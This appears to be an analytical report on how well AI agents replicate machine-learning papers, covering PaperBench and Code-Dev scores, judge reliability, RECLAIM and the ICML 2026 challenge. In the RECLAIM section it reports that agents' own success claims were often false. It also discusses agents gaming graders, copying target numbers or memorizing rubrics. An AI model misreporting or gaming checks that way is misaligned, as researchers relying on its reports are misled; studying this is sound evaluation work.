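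Chen and colleagues also compared the papers on which AiScientist with GLM-5 scored high with those on which it scored low. On the high-scoring papers, the agent spent more of its steps checking its work and ran fewer experiments. They suggest that it produced useful code earlier in those attempts, but the high-scoring papers may also be easier and need less experimentation.

The lead of GLM-5 with AiScientist over GPT-5.5 with Codex is 4.28 points. It scored higher on 14 of the 20 papers, but the size of the difference varies greatly from paper to paper, with a standard deviation of about 9.9 points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

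4.28 ± 2.09 × 9.9 / √20, or about −0.3 to 8.9 points

The interval just includes zero, so the evidence for a real lead is suggestive but not strong. The interval also does not fully separate variation between papers from chance variation between attempts. The main results have no error bars, and Chen and colleagues note that the cost of grading limited how often they could repeat the evaluation.

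One round of grading for all 20 papers cost about $832, or $42 per paper. Grading an attempt cost more than producing it for all three agents in the table. In 2025, by contrast, Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour run of o1 with IterativeAgent cost $400 per paper, while grading cost $66.

Agents had already scored higher on PaperBench than the 21% that Chen and colleagues describe as the best previously reported score. OpenAI published a score of 24% for o4-mini in April 2025, and the PaperBench paper contains scores above 21% for o1 with IterativeAgent. Compared with those results, the improvement to 33.73% is closer to ten points than to thirteen.

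### Easy and hard papers

Scores varied widely between papers. GPT-5.5 with Codex scored 57.1% on its best paper and 1.5% on its worst. The table shows 12 of the 20 papers, ordered by GPT-5.5's score.

| Subject of the paper | GPT-5.5 with Codex | GLM-5 with AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash with AiScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting image models to new tasks with masks | 57.1% | 44.1% | 36.8% |
| Approximating complicated probability distributions | 56.7% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
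| A general method for inference from simulations | 52.9% | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| How a training method makes language models less toxic | 45.7% | 40.6% | 30.0% |
| Inferring a simulator's settings from its output | 41.7% | 49.3% | 64.9% |
| Training neural networks to solve physics equations | 40.6% | 58.8% | 49.9% |
| Making language models follow their prompts more closely | 32.3% | 14.8% | 20.1% |
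| Combining several learners in reinforcement learning | 18.2% | 31.7% | 19.9% |
| Reinforcement learning for tasks not known in advance | 14.1% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Predicting which examples a language model will forget | 9.4% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Using explanations to improve reinforcement learning | 7.9% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Forgetting during further reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 8.3% | 10.1% |

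No agent came close to meeting all the requirements of any paper. The highest score was 64.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash on the simulator paper.

Much of the variation in scores is between fields of research. GPT-5.5 averaged 10% on PaperBench's four reinforcement learning papers and 50% on its three papers about probabilistic methods, which include both papers on simulations. The two AiScientist agents averaged 19% and 20% on reinforcement learning and 53% and 56% on probabilistic methods.

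Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar but smaller gap in 2025, averaging 14% on the reinforcement-learning papers and 30% on the probabilistic ones. Reinforcement-learning experiments usually require a working simulated environment and long training runs, which could make them harder to finish within the time limit. But the two groups contain only seven papers in total, so other features of these papers might explain the difference just as well.

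The number of requirements in a paper's rubric does not explain the spread in scores. GPT-5.5 scored about 41% both on the paper with the most requirements, which is about solving physics equations, and on the one with the fewest.

The improvement since 2025 was also uneven. GLM-5 with AiScientist scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent on 17 of the 20 papers. On the paper about approximating probability distributions, the score rose from 25% to 61%. But on the paper about using explanations in reinforcement learning, Claude scored 20%, about twice as much as either AiScientist agent. Comparisons on any single paper are uncertain because the judge changed, and the differences also include the effect of the scaffold.

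Because scores vary this widely between papers, the result of a smaller test such as PaperBench-10 depends on which papers it includes. GPT-5.5 averaged 43% on its ten best papers and 16% on its ten worst. The average for ten randomly chosen papers would typically differ from the 20-paper average by about four points. OpenAI chose its ten by the size of their data files, and the PaperBench sections of its cards do not list them, so outside researchers cannot use these per-paper scores to estimate whether the subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark.

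## Scores for the code alone

The highest scores published under PaperBench's name come from Code-Dev, the version in which a judge reads the agent's code without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev in April 2025. Alibaba reported 93.0% for its own model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, which appears to be the highest score for a standard scaffold as of early October.

Most of the 2026 scores come from companies testing their own models against competitors'. There is little direct evidence on whether the high-scoring code works. On a computer science benchmark that does run agents' code, 58% of the best agent's attempts passed.

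### Why developers test only the code

The full benchmark needs a GPU while the agent works and another for the fresh run. Code-Dev needs neither, and the judge has fewer requirements to grade. Starace and colleagues estimate that this lowers the grading cost from $66 to $10 per paper. They also expect agents to need only half as much time, since the agents do not have to run the experiments. For o1 with IterativeAgent, they estimate the following costs for one attempt at each of the 20 papers, not counting GPUs.

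| Expense | Full benchmark | Code-Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Grading | $1,320 | $200 |
| Total | $9,320 | $4,200 |

The savings grow when a company tests several models and repeats each test. Alibaba's August table covers five models and 31 tests, including PaperBench. Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot AI, the other company with many Code-Dev results, explains why it chose this version, but cost is a plausible reason.

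Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a rough, preliminary sign of how an agent would do on the full benchmark. They consider the argument that grading only the code could be enough in principle, since code that correctly implemented everything in a paper would run and produce the paper's results. They reject this argument in practice because a judge cannot fully establish that code is correct without running it.

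### The first Code-Dev score

Starace and colleagues published a Code-Dev score for only one model, o1, which scored 43.4% (standard error 0.8 points) with IterativeAgent and high reasoning effort. The same model and scaffold scored 24.4% on the full benchmark.

They also measured how closely o1's scores on the two versions were related. The correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The best-fitting line, with scores written as fractions, was

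full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

For a Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line gives a full score of 24.5%, almost exactly what o1 achieved. This agreement doesn't test the line, because a line fitted this way always passes through the average of the data. The correlation of 0.48 is more informative. Its square is 0.23, so differences in the code score account for only about 23% of the variation in the full score. Starace and colleagues call the relationship weak.

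The formula is also unreliable for converting more recent scores, because it describes a single model that rarely got its experiments to produce the published results. A newer agent might write equally good code but run it much better, and its full score would then be higher than the line predicts. None of the models in the 2026 tables below appears to have a published percentage for the full benchmark on all 20 papers, so researchers cannot yet fit a new line.

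### Moonshot AI's results for Kimi K2.5

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a PaperBench score of 63.5% for its model. The results table labels the test "PaperBench (CodeDev)", and the appendix on evaluation settings confirms that all the PaperBench scores are for this version.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Code-Dev score | Marked as Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
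| Claude Opus 4.5 | Extended thinking | 72.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 63.7% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Thinking on | 63.5% | Moonshot's own model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Thinking on | 47.1% | No |

Moonshot AI averaged its coding results over five runs. According to the footnotes in its *Kimi K2.5* announcement, the company tested competing models itself when they had no public score, under the same conditions as K2.5. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 should therefore be fair in its setup. The DeepSeek score is not marked as one of Moonshot's own tests, so it may come from another source and a different setup.

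Claude's lead of more than nine points is meaningful if the five runs were reasonably consistent. The 0.2-point difference between GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 is too small to rank them. Moonshot gives no error bars or scores for individual papers, so readers cannot check whether Claude was better across the benchmark or gained most of its lead on a few papers.

Moonshot also describes the setup incompletely. It reports that the model could hold 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in memory, but does not give the scaffold, judge or time limit for PaperBench. Another team could run Code-Dev on Kimi K2.5 but would not know whether it was repeating Moonshot's test.

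The score has also circulated without the "CodeDev" label. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Kimi K2.5 at 63.5% on "PaperBench" and describes the benchmark as a test of implementation, experiments and reproduction of results. A visitor could easily conclude that the model had replicated most of the papers' work. The site marks the score as self-reported and lists no verified PaperBench results.

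### Alibaba's results for Qwen3.8-Max

In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published Code-Dev scores for two of its own models and three American competitors.

| Model | Developer | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | OpenAI | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 64.8% |

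The team used BasicAgent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and averaged three runs of at most 12 hours each. They labelled the test "PaperBench" in the results table and stated only in a note below it that the scores are for Code-Dev.

Alibaba evidently ran all five models on PaperBench itself, since it gives one set of conditions and no outside source. For several other benchmarks in the same table, it says that competitors' scores came from official leaderboards or other companies. No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the PaperBench tests.

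The table is better evidence about the models than scores from separate reports, because the scaffold, judge and time limit were the same for every model. Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Qwen warns that this model's results "may involve fallbacks", which presumably means that another model handled some of the requests.

The largest difference is between two Alibaba models. Qwen3.8-Max scored 28 points higher than its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, under the same conditions. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect training aimed at tasks like PaperBench as well as a general improvement in coding.

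The order of the top three is less certain. Alibaba gives no error bars, but the standard error for o1 in 2025 offers a rough guide. If each of the new averages had the same standard error of 0.8 points, the standard error of the difference between two models would be

√(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.1 points

Qwen3.8-Max's lead of 2.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol would then be slightly more than twice the standard error, which is some evidence of a real difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 1.7 points over Fable 5 would be well within the range of chance. The calculation also leaves out variation between papers.

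Scores this high with BasicAgent also suggest that newer models have largely overcome early stopping. A model that scores around 90% may still stop early, but only after writing code for most of what the rubrics require.

Qwen3.8-Max ranks first on PaperBench but on none of the 11 other coding tests in the table. It led PaperBench by almost 13 points, but scored 55.9 to Claude Opus 4.8's 69.4 on NL2Repo-Bench, which, as its name indicates, tests turning a natural-language description into a code repository.

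Writing code from a research paper may require different skills. Memorization is also possible, and it could extend to the grading requirements, because the rubrics have been public since April 2025. Nothing in Alibaba's results shows that this happened. OpenAI keeps a separate set of papers for internal use that could help detect memorization, but neither company's table includes results on those papers.

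Internet access could also inflate scores. Alibaba says it blocked commands that tried to download the target repository in NL2Repo-Bench, but for PaperBench it mentions neither a block nor a search of the agents' logs. It may have followed the benchmark's usual rules without saying so.

Outside researchers could resolve some of these questions by repeating the test. Alibaba has released the weights of the model on which Qwen3.8-Max is based, but that model has 2.4 trillion parameters and is expensive to run. Qwen3.8-Max is a hosted version with extra features, including built-in tools, so a test of the downloadable model would not be an exact repeat.

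### How reliable the judge is

Code can satisfy a judge and still fail when someone runs it. The judge grades each requirement separately, so it may approve the code that prepares a dataset and the code that trains a model even if the training code cannot read the prepared dataset. The original PaperBench judge also ranks a submission's files by relevance and reads only the top ten for each requirement, so it can miss a mistake in another file.

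Starace and colleagues checked their judge against human grades for partial replications of five papers. The judge based on o3-mini matched the human grades on 83% of the requirements, averaged across papers, compared with 74% for one based on GPT-4o and 48% for random guesses. These figures combine all three types of requirement, so the accuracy on code alone could be higher or lower.

Agreement with human graders is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the code works, because people can also overlook bugs. The comparison didn't include Claude Opus 4.6, the judge in Alibaba's test, and Alibaba reports no accuracy for it.

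This matters because a lenient judge can produce a high score from code with many errors. Suppose p is the proportion of requirements that the code really meets, a is the chance that the judge passes a correct requirement, and b is the chance that it passes an incorrect one. If all requirements have equal weight, the expected score is

score = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose the judge passes 98% of correct requirements. A score of 93% then means that the code meets about 94% of the requirements if the judge also passes 10% of incorrect ones, about 90% if it passes half of them, and 72% if it passes 80% of them. To interpret the score, readers would need Alibaba to publish how often the judge approves incorrect code.

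A judge might also favor models from its own family. Alibaba's table shows no obvious sign of this, since the Claude judge ranked both Claude models below Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. A smaller bias is still possible, because no one knows how an unbiased judge would rank the models.

### Evidence from running the code

The most direct check would be to take the submissions that scored about 90%, run them on a fresh machine and grade the other two types of leaf. Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot reports having done this, so the best direct evidence comes from the full PaperBench runs of 2025, in which agents earned most of their points for code and very few for matching results.

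The problem is probably smaller for current models than those runs suggest. Some of the code may have been correct but unused, so a missing result doesn't prove its code was wrong.

*SA-Bench* (2026) measures semantic alignment, or how closely a generated repository matches the meaning of the paper it is supposed to implement. On six papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with BasicAgent scored between 0.205 and 0.374. It worked on each paper for 16 to 22 minutes, far less than the 12 hours Alibaba allowed.

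The lowest of the six scores went to a repository with 29 Python files and the highest to one with eight files, so more code did not mean a closer match to the paper. The best repository scored 0.870 on one of the score's four parts and 0.083 on another, which shows that code can follow some aspects of a paper closely and miss others almost entirely.

These scores are far below the Code-Dev results, but the model, papers and scoring method are all different. They suggest that plausible code may not be faithful to its paper. They can't be used to estimate how much of Qwen3.8-Max's code is wrong, and semantic alignment is not the same as passing a test.

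*FrontierCS 2* (2026), published in October, tests code by executing it. Its designers take the repository for a computer science paper, delete the code for the paper's main contribution and ask an agent to write a replacement, which has to meet the standard set by the deleted code. Its 48 tasks come from 13 areas of computer science, so the benchmark covers much more than machine learning.

The agent can submit changes for scoring while it works, so it gets feedback that PaperBench does not provide. It cannot see the original solution, the evaluation program or the tests used for the final result. The hidden tests make it harder to score well with code that handles only a few known examples.

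The designers tested 12 models, each with one harness and one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code did best, passing 58% of its attempts. Every other agent passed fewer than half. All the agents failed the same 16 tasks, a third of the benchmark. Different agents lead at different spending limits per attempt.

A score of 58% corresponds to 28 of the 48 tasks. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 72%, so the lead over the second-best agent may be partly luck. Even so, a very recent model, in its developer's own harness, often failed to replace a paper's contribution with code that met the required standard.

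FrontierCS 2 is easier than PaperBench in one respect, because the agent starts with a working repository from which only part of the code is missing. In another respect it is harder. An agent has to pass a task as a whole, whereas PaperBench gives credit for each requirement. This difference can have a large effect. If a program has ten essential parts and an agent gets each one right 93% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

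0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

The agent would score 93% on the individual parts but produce a fully correct program only 48% of the time. In practice, errors tend to occur together, so more programs would have none. But even a perfectly accurate judge could give an agent a Code-Dev score above 90% when many of its programs would fail if tested as a whole.

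## Reproducing the main claim of newly published papers

RECLAIM (Salunkhe et al., September 2026) tests whether an agent can reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released everything needed. For papers without code, the best rate was 15%.

None of the four agents used a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so these rates may understate what the strongest agents of 2026 can do. In a public challenge that summer, participants who could use any agent verified at least one claim in about half of the ICML 2026 papers they examined, but under much looser rules.

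### How RECLAIM sets the target

In each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues looked for the experiment that needed the fewest resources but still supported the central claim, rather than the largest model or longest list of tests that papers usually emphasize. Before running any agents, they recorded the published value and the performance that would count as a success.

The agent receives the paper, its supplementary files, links to whatever the authors released, and the target value. It does not receive the settings that produce the value, so it has to work them out from the paper. It also has to install the software and decide how to use its GPU time.

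The agent knows the target number, so it could report it without running the experiment. To catch this, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traces every reported number to the command that produced it and can recompute results from the saved files. A number copied from the paper earns zero points. The judge does not rerun the experiment, but human graders who scored the same attempts mostly agreed with its verdicts.

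Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to check what was available for each paper in a sample of 1,000. The model completed the check for 687 papers, of which 620 were suitable. The researchers then selected 200 of these, starting with the cheapest experiments in each cost range, and checked them by hand to choose the final 100. They excluded experiments that need more than 96 hours on an H100, a powerful data-center GPU, and papers that depend on paid online services. The benchmark therefore leans toward experiments that are relatively cheap to repeat.

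The papers fall into three tiers according to what their authors released.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Papers in RECLAIM | Share of the 687 checked papers | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | Run or test the model | 34 | 33% | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 33 | 44% | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the method, then run it | 33 | 13% | 15% |

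The remaining 10% of the checked papers had no experiments or relied on materials that the agent could not obtain.

### Success rates by agent and tier

Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models in the same simple scaffold, giving each model one attempt per paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7 have publicly released weights. The fourth model, Muse Spark 1.2, is available through Meta's online service.

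The judge confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts, or 18%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the most confirmed reproductions, with 27 of the 100 papers, while MiniMax-M2.7 had ten. Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together accounted for the other 36.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of 34 papers in the Run tier (41%), 9 of 33 in the Retrain tier (27%) and 4 of 33 in the Reimplement tier (12%). Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced the most papers in the Reimplement tier, with five, but a difference of one paper is too small to show whether it is better than DeepSeek at working without code.

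The difference between DeepSeek's rates in the Run and Reimplement tiers is more convincing. A standard test divides the difference between two rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (0.412 − 0.121) / √[0.269 × 0.731 × (1/34 + 1/33)] ≈ 2.7

Here 0.269 is the success rate for the two tiers combined, and 0.731 is the failure rate. Values above about 2 are unlikely to come from chance alone. The same calculation for Run and Retrain gives only 1.2, so DeepSeek's apparent difficulty with retraining could be due to chance.

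The other three agents' success rates differed less between those two tiers, by no more than nine percentage points. All four agents did worst in the Reimplement tier, where together they succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts (10%), compared with 60 of 268 (22%) when the authors had released code.

RECLAIM has almost equal numbers of papers in each tier so that the tiers are easy to compare, but authors at NeurIPS release their code more often than this. Weighting DeepSeek's rates by the tiers' actual shares gives

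(0.33 × 41.2% + 0.44 × 27.3% + 0.13 × 12.1%) / 0.90 ≈ 30%

This is a rough estimate of how often the agent would succeed on NeurIPS papers that meet RECLAIM's conditions. It may be slightly high, because the benchmark favors experiments that need little compute.

### Why released code is not always enough

On RECLAIM, an agent fails on three out of five papers with code, data and a trained model, while some agents pass nearly every task on CORE-Bench v1.1. These results are hard to compare because the models differ and because CORE-Bench repeated the experiments when designing its tasks, whereas RECLAIM checked only that the materials were available.

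RECLAIM also grades an agent's result against the number in the paper, not the output of the released code. If the code and the paper disagree, an agent can run the code correctly and still miss the target. For seven RECLAIM papers, the released files specify a different setting from the paper.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language-model system to compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87 of the papers, but only eight had code that the system could find for every result it traced. The system reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or code that did something different from what the paper described. Machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged only 1.7% incorrect.

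RECLAIM needs code for just one result per paper, so incomplete releases affect it less than one might expect from these figures. The code may also run poorly on the agent's machine. The processors in RECLAIM's cluster use a different design from those in most servers, and some software packages have no ready-made version for them.

Even so, using the authors' code seems to help. Agents ran the authors' main program in 58 of the 73 successful attempts and in 160 of the 299 failed attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues classified. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the failures include many papers that had no code.

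### Partial results

The agents differed more in how close they came to reproducing a paper's main claim than in how often they succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues count a score of at least 8 out of 10 from the judge as a reproduction, and at least 6 as at least a partial result.

In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 obtained at least a partial result on 23 of the 33 papers (70%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22 (67%) and MiniMax-M2.7 on nine (27%). Full reproduction rates in the same tier varied less, from 15% to 27% across the four agents.

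The gap between the best and worst agents is fairly small when measured by success rate, but it would be large on a benchmark that gave credit for partial results. DeepSeek's result for the Retrain tier could be 67% or 27%, depending on the threshold for success.

### How agents used their GPU time

Each attempt had a fixed allowance of GPU time, based on an estimate of what the chosen experiment requires. The published totals are consistent with allowances of 8 H100-hours for 59 papers, 32 for 29 papers and 96 for the remaining 12.

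Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the hours they were granted. Across all attempts, the agents used only 18.5% of the total hours available, partly because the 12 most demanding papers account for nearly half of that total. The agents made 48 attempts at these papers, spent about six hours on each, and succeeded once.

| Agent | Share of all granted GPU time used | Average cost per attempt |
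|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.2% | $13.66 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 21.8% | $18.56 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.6% | $10.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.4% | $6.17 |

More computing time would probably not have helped most of the failed attempts, because an agent that cannot get its training code to work cannot use the extra hours. The experiments may still have needed a lot of computing.

Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that papers with large computing needs are also harder in other ways, since they more often require a full training run. Papers that need less computing may only require testing a model their authors already trained. The group with the largest computing needs has just 12 papers, so other differences between the papers could also contribute.

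Some agents may have stopped too soon, as the first PaperBench agents did. RECLAIM's scaffold ends an attempt when the model replies without using a tool, but also after 300 rounds, so an attempt that ended with hours left may have reached the round limit.

GPU time made up 78% of the cost of running the agents. Counting failed attempts, each confirmed reproduction cost an average of $66. The average was about $50 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about $61 for MiniMax-M2.7, even though each MiniMax attempt cost less than half as much as a DeepSeek attempt. These figures exclude grading.

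### What the agents claimed

At the end of each attempt, the agent had to state whether it had reproduced the result. The agents gave a readable answer in 359 attempts and claimed success in 128 of them, while the judge confirmed 73 successes.

The models' claims erred in both directions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the judge credited it with only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the judge credited it with 27, so it must have left at least eight successes unclaimed.

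The overall totals understate the number of false claims, because DeepSeek's unclaimed successes partly offset them. MiniMax made at least 33 claims that the judge did not confirm. Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together claimed 66 successes and had 36 confirmed, so at least 30 of their claims were also unconfirmed. At least 63 of the 128 claims, about half, were therefore wrong by the judge's standard.

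A researcher who relied on these agents' own reports would accept many failed reproductions as successful. In the DeepSeek figures, the agent with the most successes was not the one that claimed the most successes.

### Uncertainty in the RECLAIM rates

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The four models they tested ran under different conditions. For example, they ran MiniMax-M2.7 in compressed form, which may have reduced its performance.

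Nobody attempted the same experiments by hand on the same cluster. This matters most for the 76 attempts in which an agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the accepted range. The agent may have made a mistake, but chance, different hardware or an error in the paper could also explain the difference. If all 76 counted as reproductions, the overall success rate would rise from 18% to 37%.

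The rates also depend on luck because they come from a single attempt per paper. DeepSeek's 27 successes out of 100 give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 36%.

Memorization could raise the rates. All four models are newer than the papers and may have been trained on the released code. The risk is lower in the Reimplement tier, where papers were released without code, so memorization might explain some of the difference between tiers.

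### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) ran as a public challenge from July 15 to August 2, 2026. Participants chose ICML 2026 papers, had coding agents test the claims, and published a logbook of the work for each paper. They could bring their own agents, and Hugging Face offered setup commands for Claude, Codex, Cursor and two other products.

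*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The logbooks covered 35,908 claims, about five per logbook.

An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. At least one claim was false or disputed in 23% of the papers. These groups can overlap, since a paper may contain both a verified claim and a false one.

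The standard behind the 51% figure is much easier to meet than RECLAIM's. Any verified claim counts, even a minor one, and several teams could try the same paper. Participants could also avoid papers that looked difficult. The 12% figure is closer to a strict measure, but it requires every listed claim to be verified instead of one central result.

Hugging Face asked agents, in its guide *Reproducing ICML 2026*, to run at least one substantial experiment for each empirical claim where feasible. Agents had to publish their scripts and logs and label small-scale tests as "toy." The guide sets no numerical tolerance, so the judge had to decide whether the evidence in each logbook was good enough.

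The first 750 participants to apply would each receive $20 of GPU credit, according to Hugging Face's launch announcement, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). That would pay for ten hours at $2 per H100-hour, the rate Salunkhe and colleagues use in their cost estimates. Many tests therefore had to be small or use no GPU at all. Tang, one of the participants, published several reproductions that needed only a CPU, including checks of mathematical results.

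Some small tests had little to do with the original experiments. In one logbook from *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, Ighomena tested a claim about a system that recommends AI agents. The test consisted of five mathematics questions, of which a model answered 80% correctly. Ighomena described the result as consistent with the paper's claim but labeled the test "toy-scale."

The scoring rewarded quantity. A claim earned two points whether the judge marked it verified or falsified, one point for a toy result and none for an inconclusive one, according to a recount that another user posted in reply to ProCreations, the second-placed participant. The top two participants published 363 and 352 logbooks, about a tenth of the total. The winner's pace of 19 per day left little time for a person to examine each one.

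The recount also found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. In one case, an agent tested a mathematical statement at the edge of the range it covers and found it false there. Another agent tested values inside the range and attributed a discrepancy near the edge to slow convergence, and the judge marked the claim as verified. A verdict in this challenge therefore applies only to the evidence in one logbook, and a claim marked "verified" may still be false.

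Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organizers rechecked every falsification, and Abid reports that some were mistaken. Others held up, including findings that a theorem was flawed and that one paper's code optimized a different quantity from the one in its theory. Several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct them.

The challenge shows that people with coding agents can check a large share of a conference's papers in under three weeks and find real mistakes. It provides much less information about the agents themselves, because participants chose their models and could help them as much as they liked, and the published totals do not separate results by model.

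### Closed models on similar tests

No one appears to have published RECLAIM results for Claude, GPT or Gemini as of early October 2026. The closest evidence about these models comes mainly from studies in other fields that also counted how many papers or results an agent reproduced.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) ran two agents three times on each of 54 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. GPT-5.3-Codex with Codex failed to complete 14% to 21% of the tasks, depending on the run, and gave wrong results for about a quarter of the rest.

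On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex with Codex scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 with Claude Code. Opus 4.6's large lead in social science may therefore have more to do with the software setup than with a general difference in skill. Both agents recognized all ten tasks for which the available code or data were insufficient, something RECLAIM's agents often failed to do when judging their own work.

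In biomedicine, Claude Code reproduced 20 of the 33 computational papers (61%) in *ClaroAI-Bench*. The agent had to find the data and code itself, which makes this test closer to RECLAIM than to CORE-Bench. With only 33 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 76%.

Results on physics papers were very different. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest overall score on *PRBench* (2026), at 34%, but no agent completed any task from reading the paper to obtaining the correct numbers. The agents were much better at understanding the methods than at reproducing the data.

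*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) introduces a workflow in which a coding agent turns a paper's claims into a list of targets and records evidence for each one. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 attempts at four papers.

This perfect score is not comparable with RECLAIM's rates. The workflow counts an attempt as complete only after the evidence passes a check, and repeated attempts divided the same paper into different targets. RECLAIM's designers chose the targets, so an agent could not improve its score by choosing easier ones.

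*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) compared closed models with Faraday, an agent trained specifically for replication. Faraday uses a 27-billion-parameter model and gives some of the work to other coding agents. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks held out of its training. An automated judge with a detailed rubric supplied the training signal, so if the same judge also graded the final test, Faraday may have gained an advantage by learning what that judge rewards.

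## Agents compared with machine-learning PhDs

OpenAI compared agents with machine-learning PhDs on three papers. The best PhD attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Agents from 2026 average between 31% and 34% on the same papers, though under a different judge. Graded on code alone, an agent from late 2025 did about as well as the best PhDs.

Later work often cites the 41.4%, sometimes next to agent scores that cover other papers or count other requirements.

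### How OpenAI measured the PhDs

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. They screened each person's CV and then gave them a test on machine learning and Git.

The team chose four of the 20 PaperBench papers and collected three independent attempts at each. These four papers are about a general method for inference from simulations, reinforcement learning for tasks not known in advance, making language models follow their prompts more closely, and adapting a trained model to new kinds of data while it is in use. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating.

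The PhDs received the same paper and addendum as the agents and nearly the same instructions. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but not the websites on the paper's blacklist. The baseline therefore measures the performance of PhDs using the AI tools of the time, and a language model may have written some of their code.

Participants worked part-time and had up to four weeks. After the first week, the team graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

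| Condition | PhDs | o1 in the comparison over time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per paper | Three, with only the best continuing after a week | Three |
| Published score | Best attempt | Average |
| Working time | Up to 48 hours, spread over as much as four weeks | 36 hours |
| GPU while working | One A10, or one faster A100 in four attempts | One A10 |
| GPU for the fresh run | One A10 | One A10 |

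The best-of-three rule favors the PhDs. Applying the same rule to o1's separate 12-hour attempts with IterativeAgent gives a rough idea of how much it matters. On the three papers in the final comparison, o1 averaged 20.0% overall, but its best attempts averaged 25.6%.

The effect could be larger for people, who may differ more than repeated runs of one model. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of three is on average

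average score + 0.85 × s

The published human scores are for the best attempts, so they don't show how a typical PhD would do. If PhDs' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best PhD would score 8.5 points above the average.

Choosing who would continue after a week could also have lowered the final score slightly, because it would have excluded anyone who started slowly but would eventually have done best.

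### How the lead changed over time

To compare progress over time, Starace and colleagues let o1 work for 36 hours with IterativeAgent. They saved its work every hour and graded the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. They used timesheets to find the PhDs' versions after similar amounts of work, and graded those too.

o1 led at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its scores mostly leveled off after that. The PhDs' scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading and understanding the paper. They pulled ahead of o1 after 24 hours.

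The 48-hour average excludes the fourth paper, on adapting a trained model to new data, because the PhD attempt at it ended at 24 hours.

Across all 20 papers, o1 scored 24.4% with a 12-hour limit and only slightly more, 26.0%, with a 36-hour limit. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could produce code quickly but could not work out how to improve its submission. They note that a 2024 study of research engineering also found that agents did better than people over short periods and worse over longer ones.

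o1 would have scored higher than the best PhDs if the test had stopped after six hours, but it was almost 15 points behind them after 48 hours.

A PhD's recorded hours are not quite equivalent to an agent's. They exclude any thinking about the paper between sessions but include time when an experiment ran unattended, for example overnight, so 48 recorded hours could mean much less than 48 hours of human effort.

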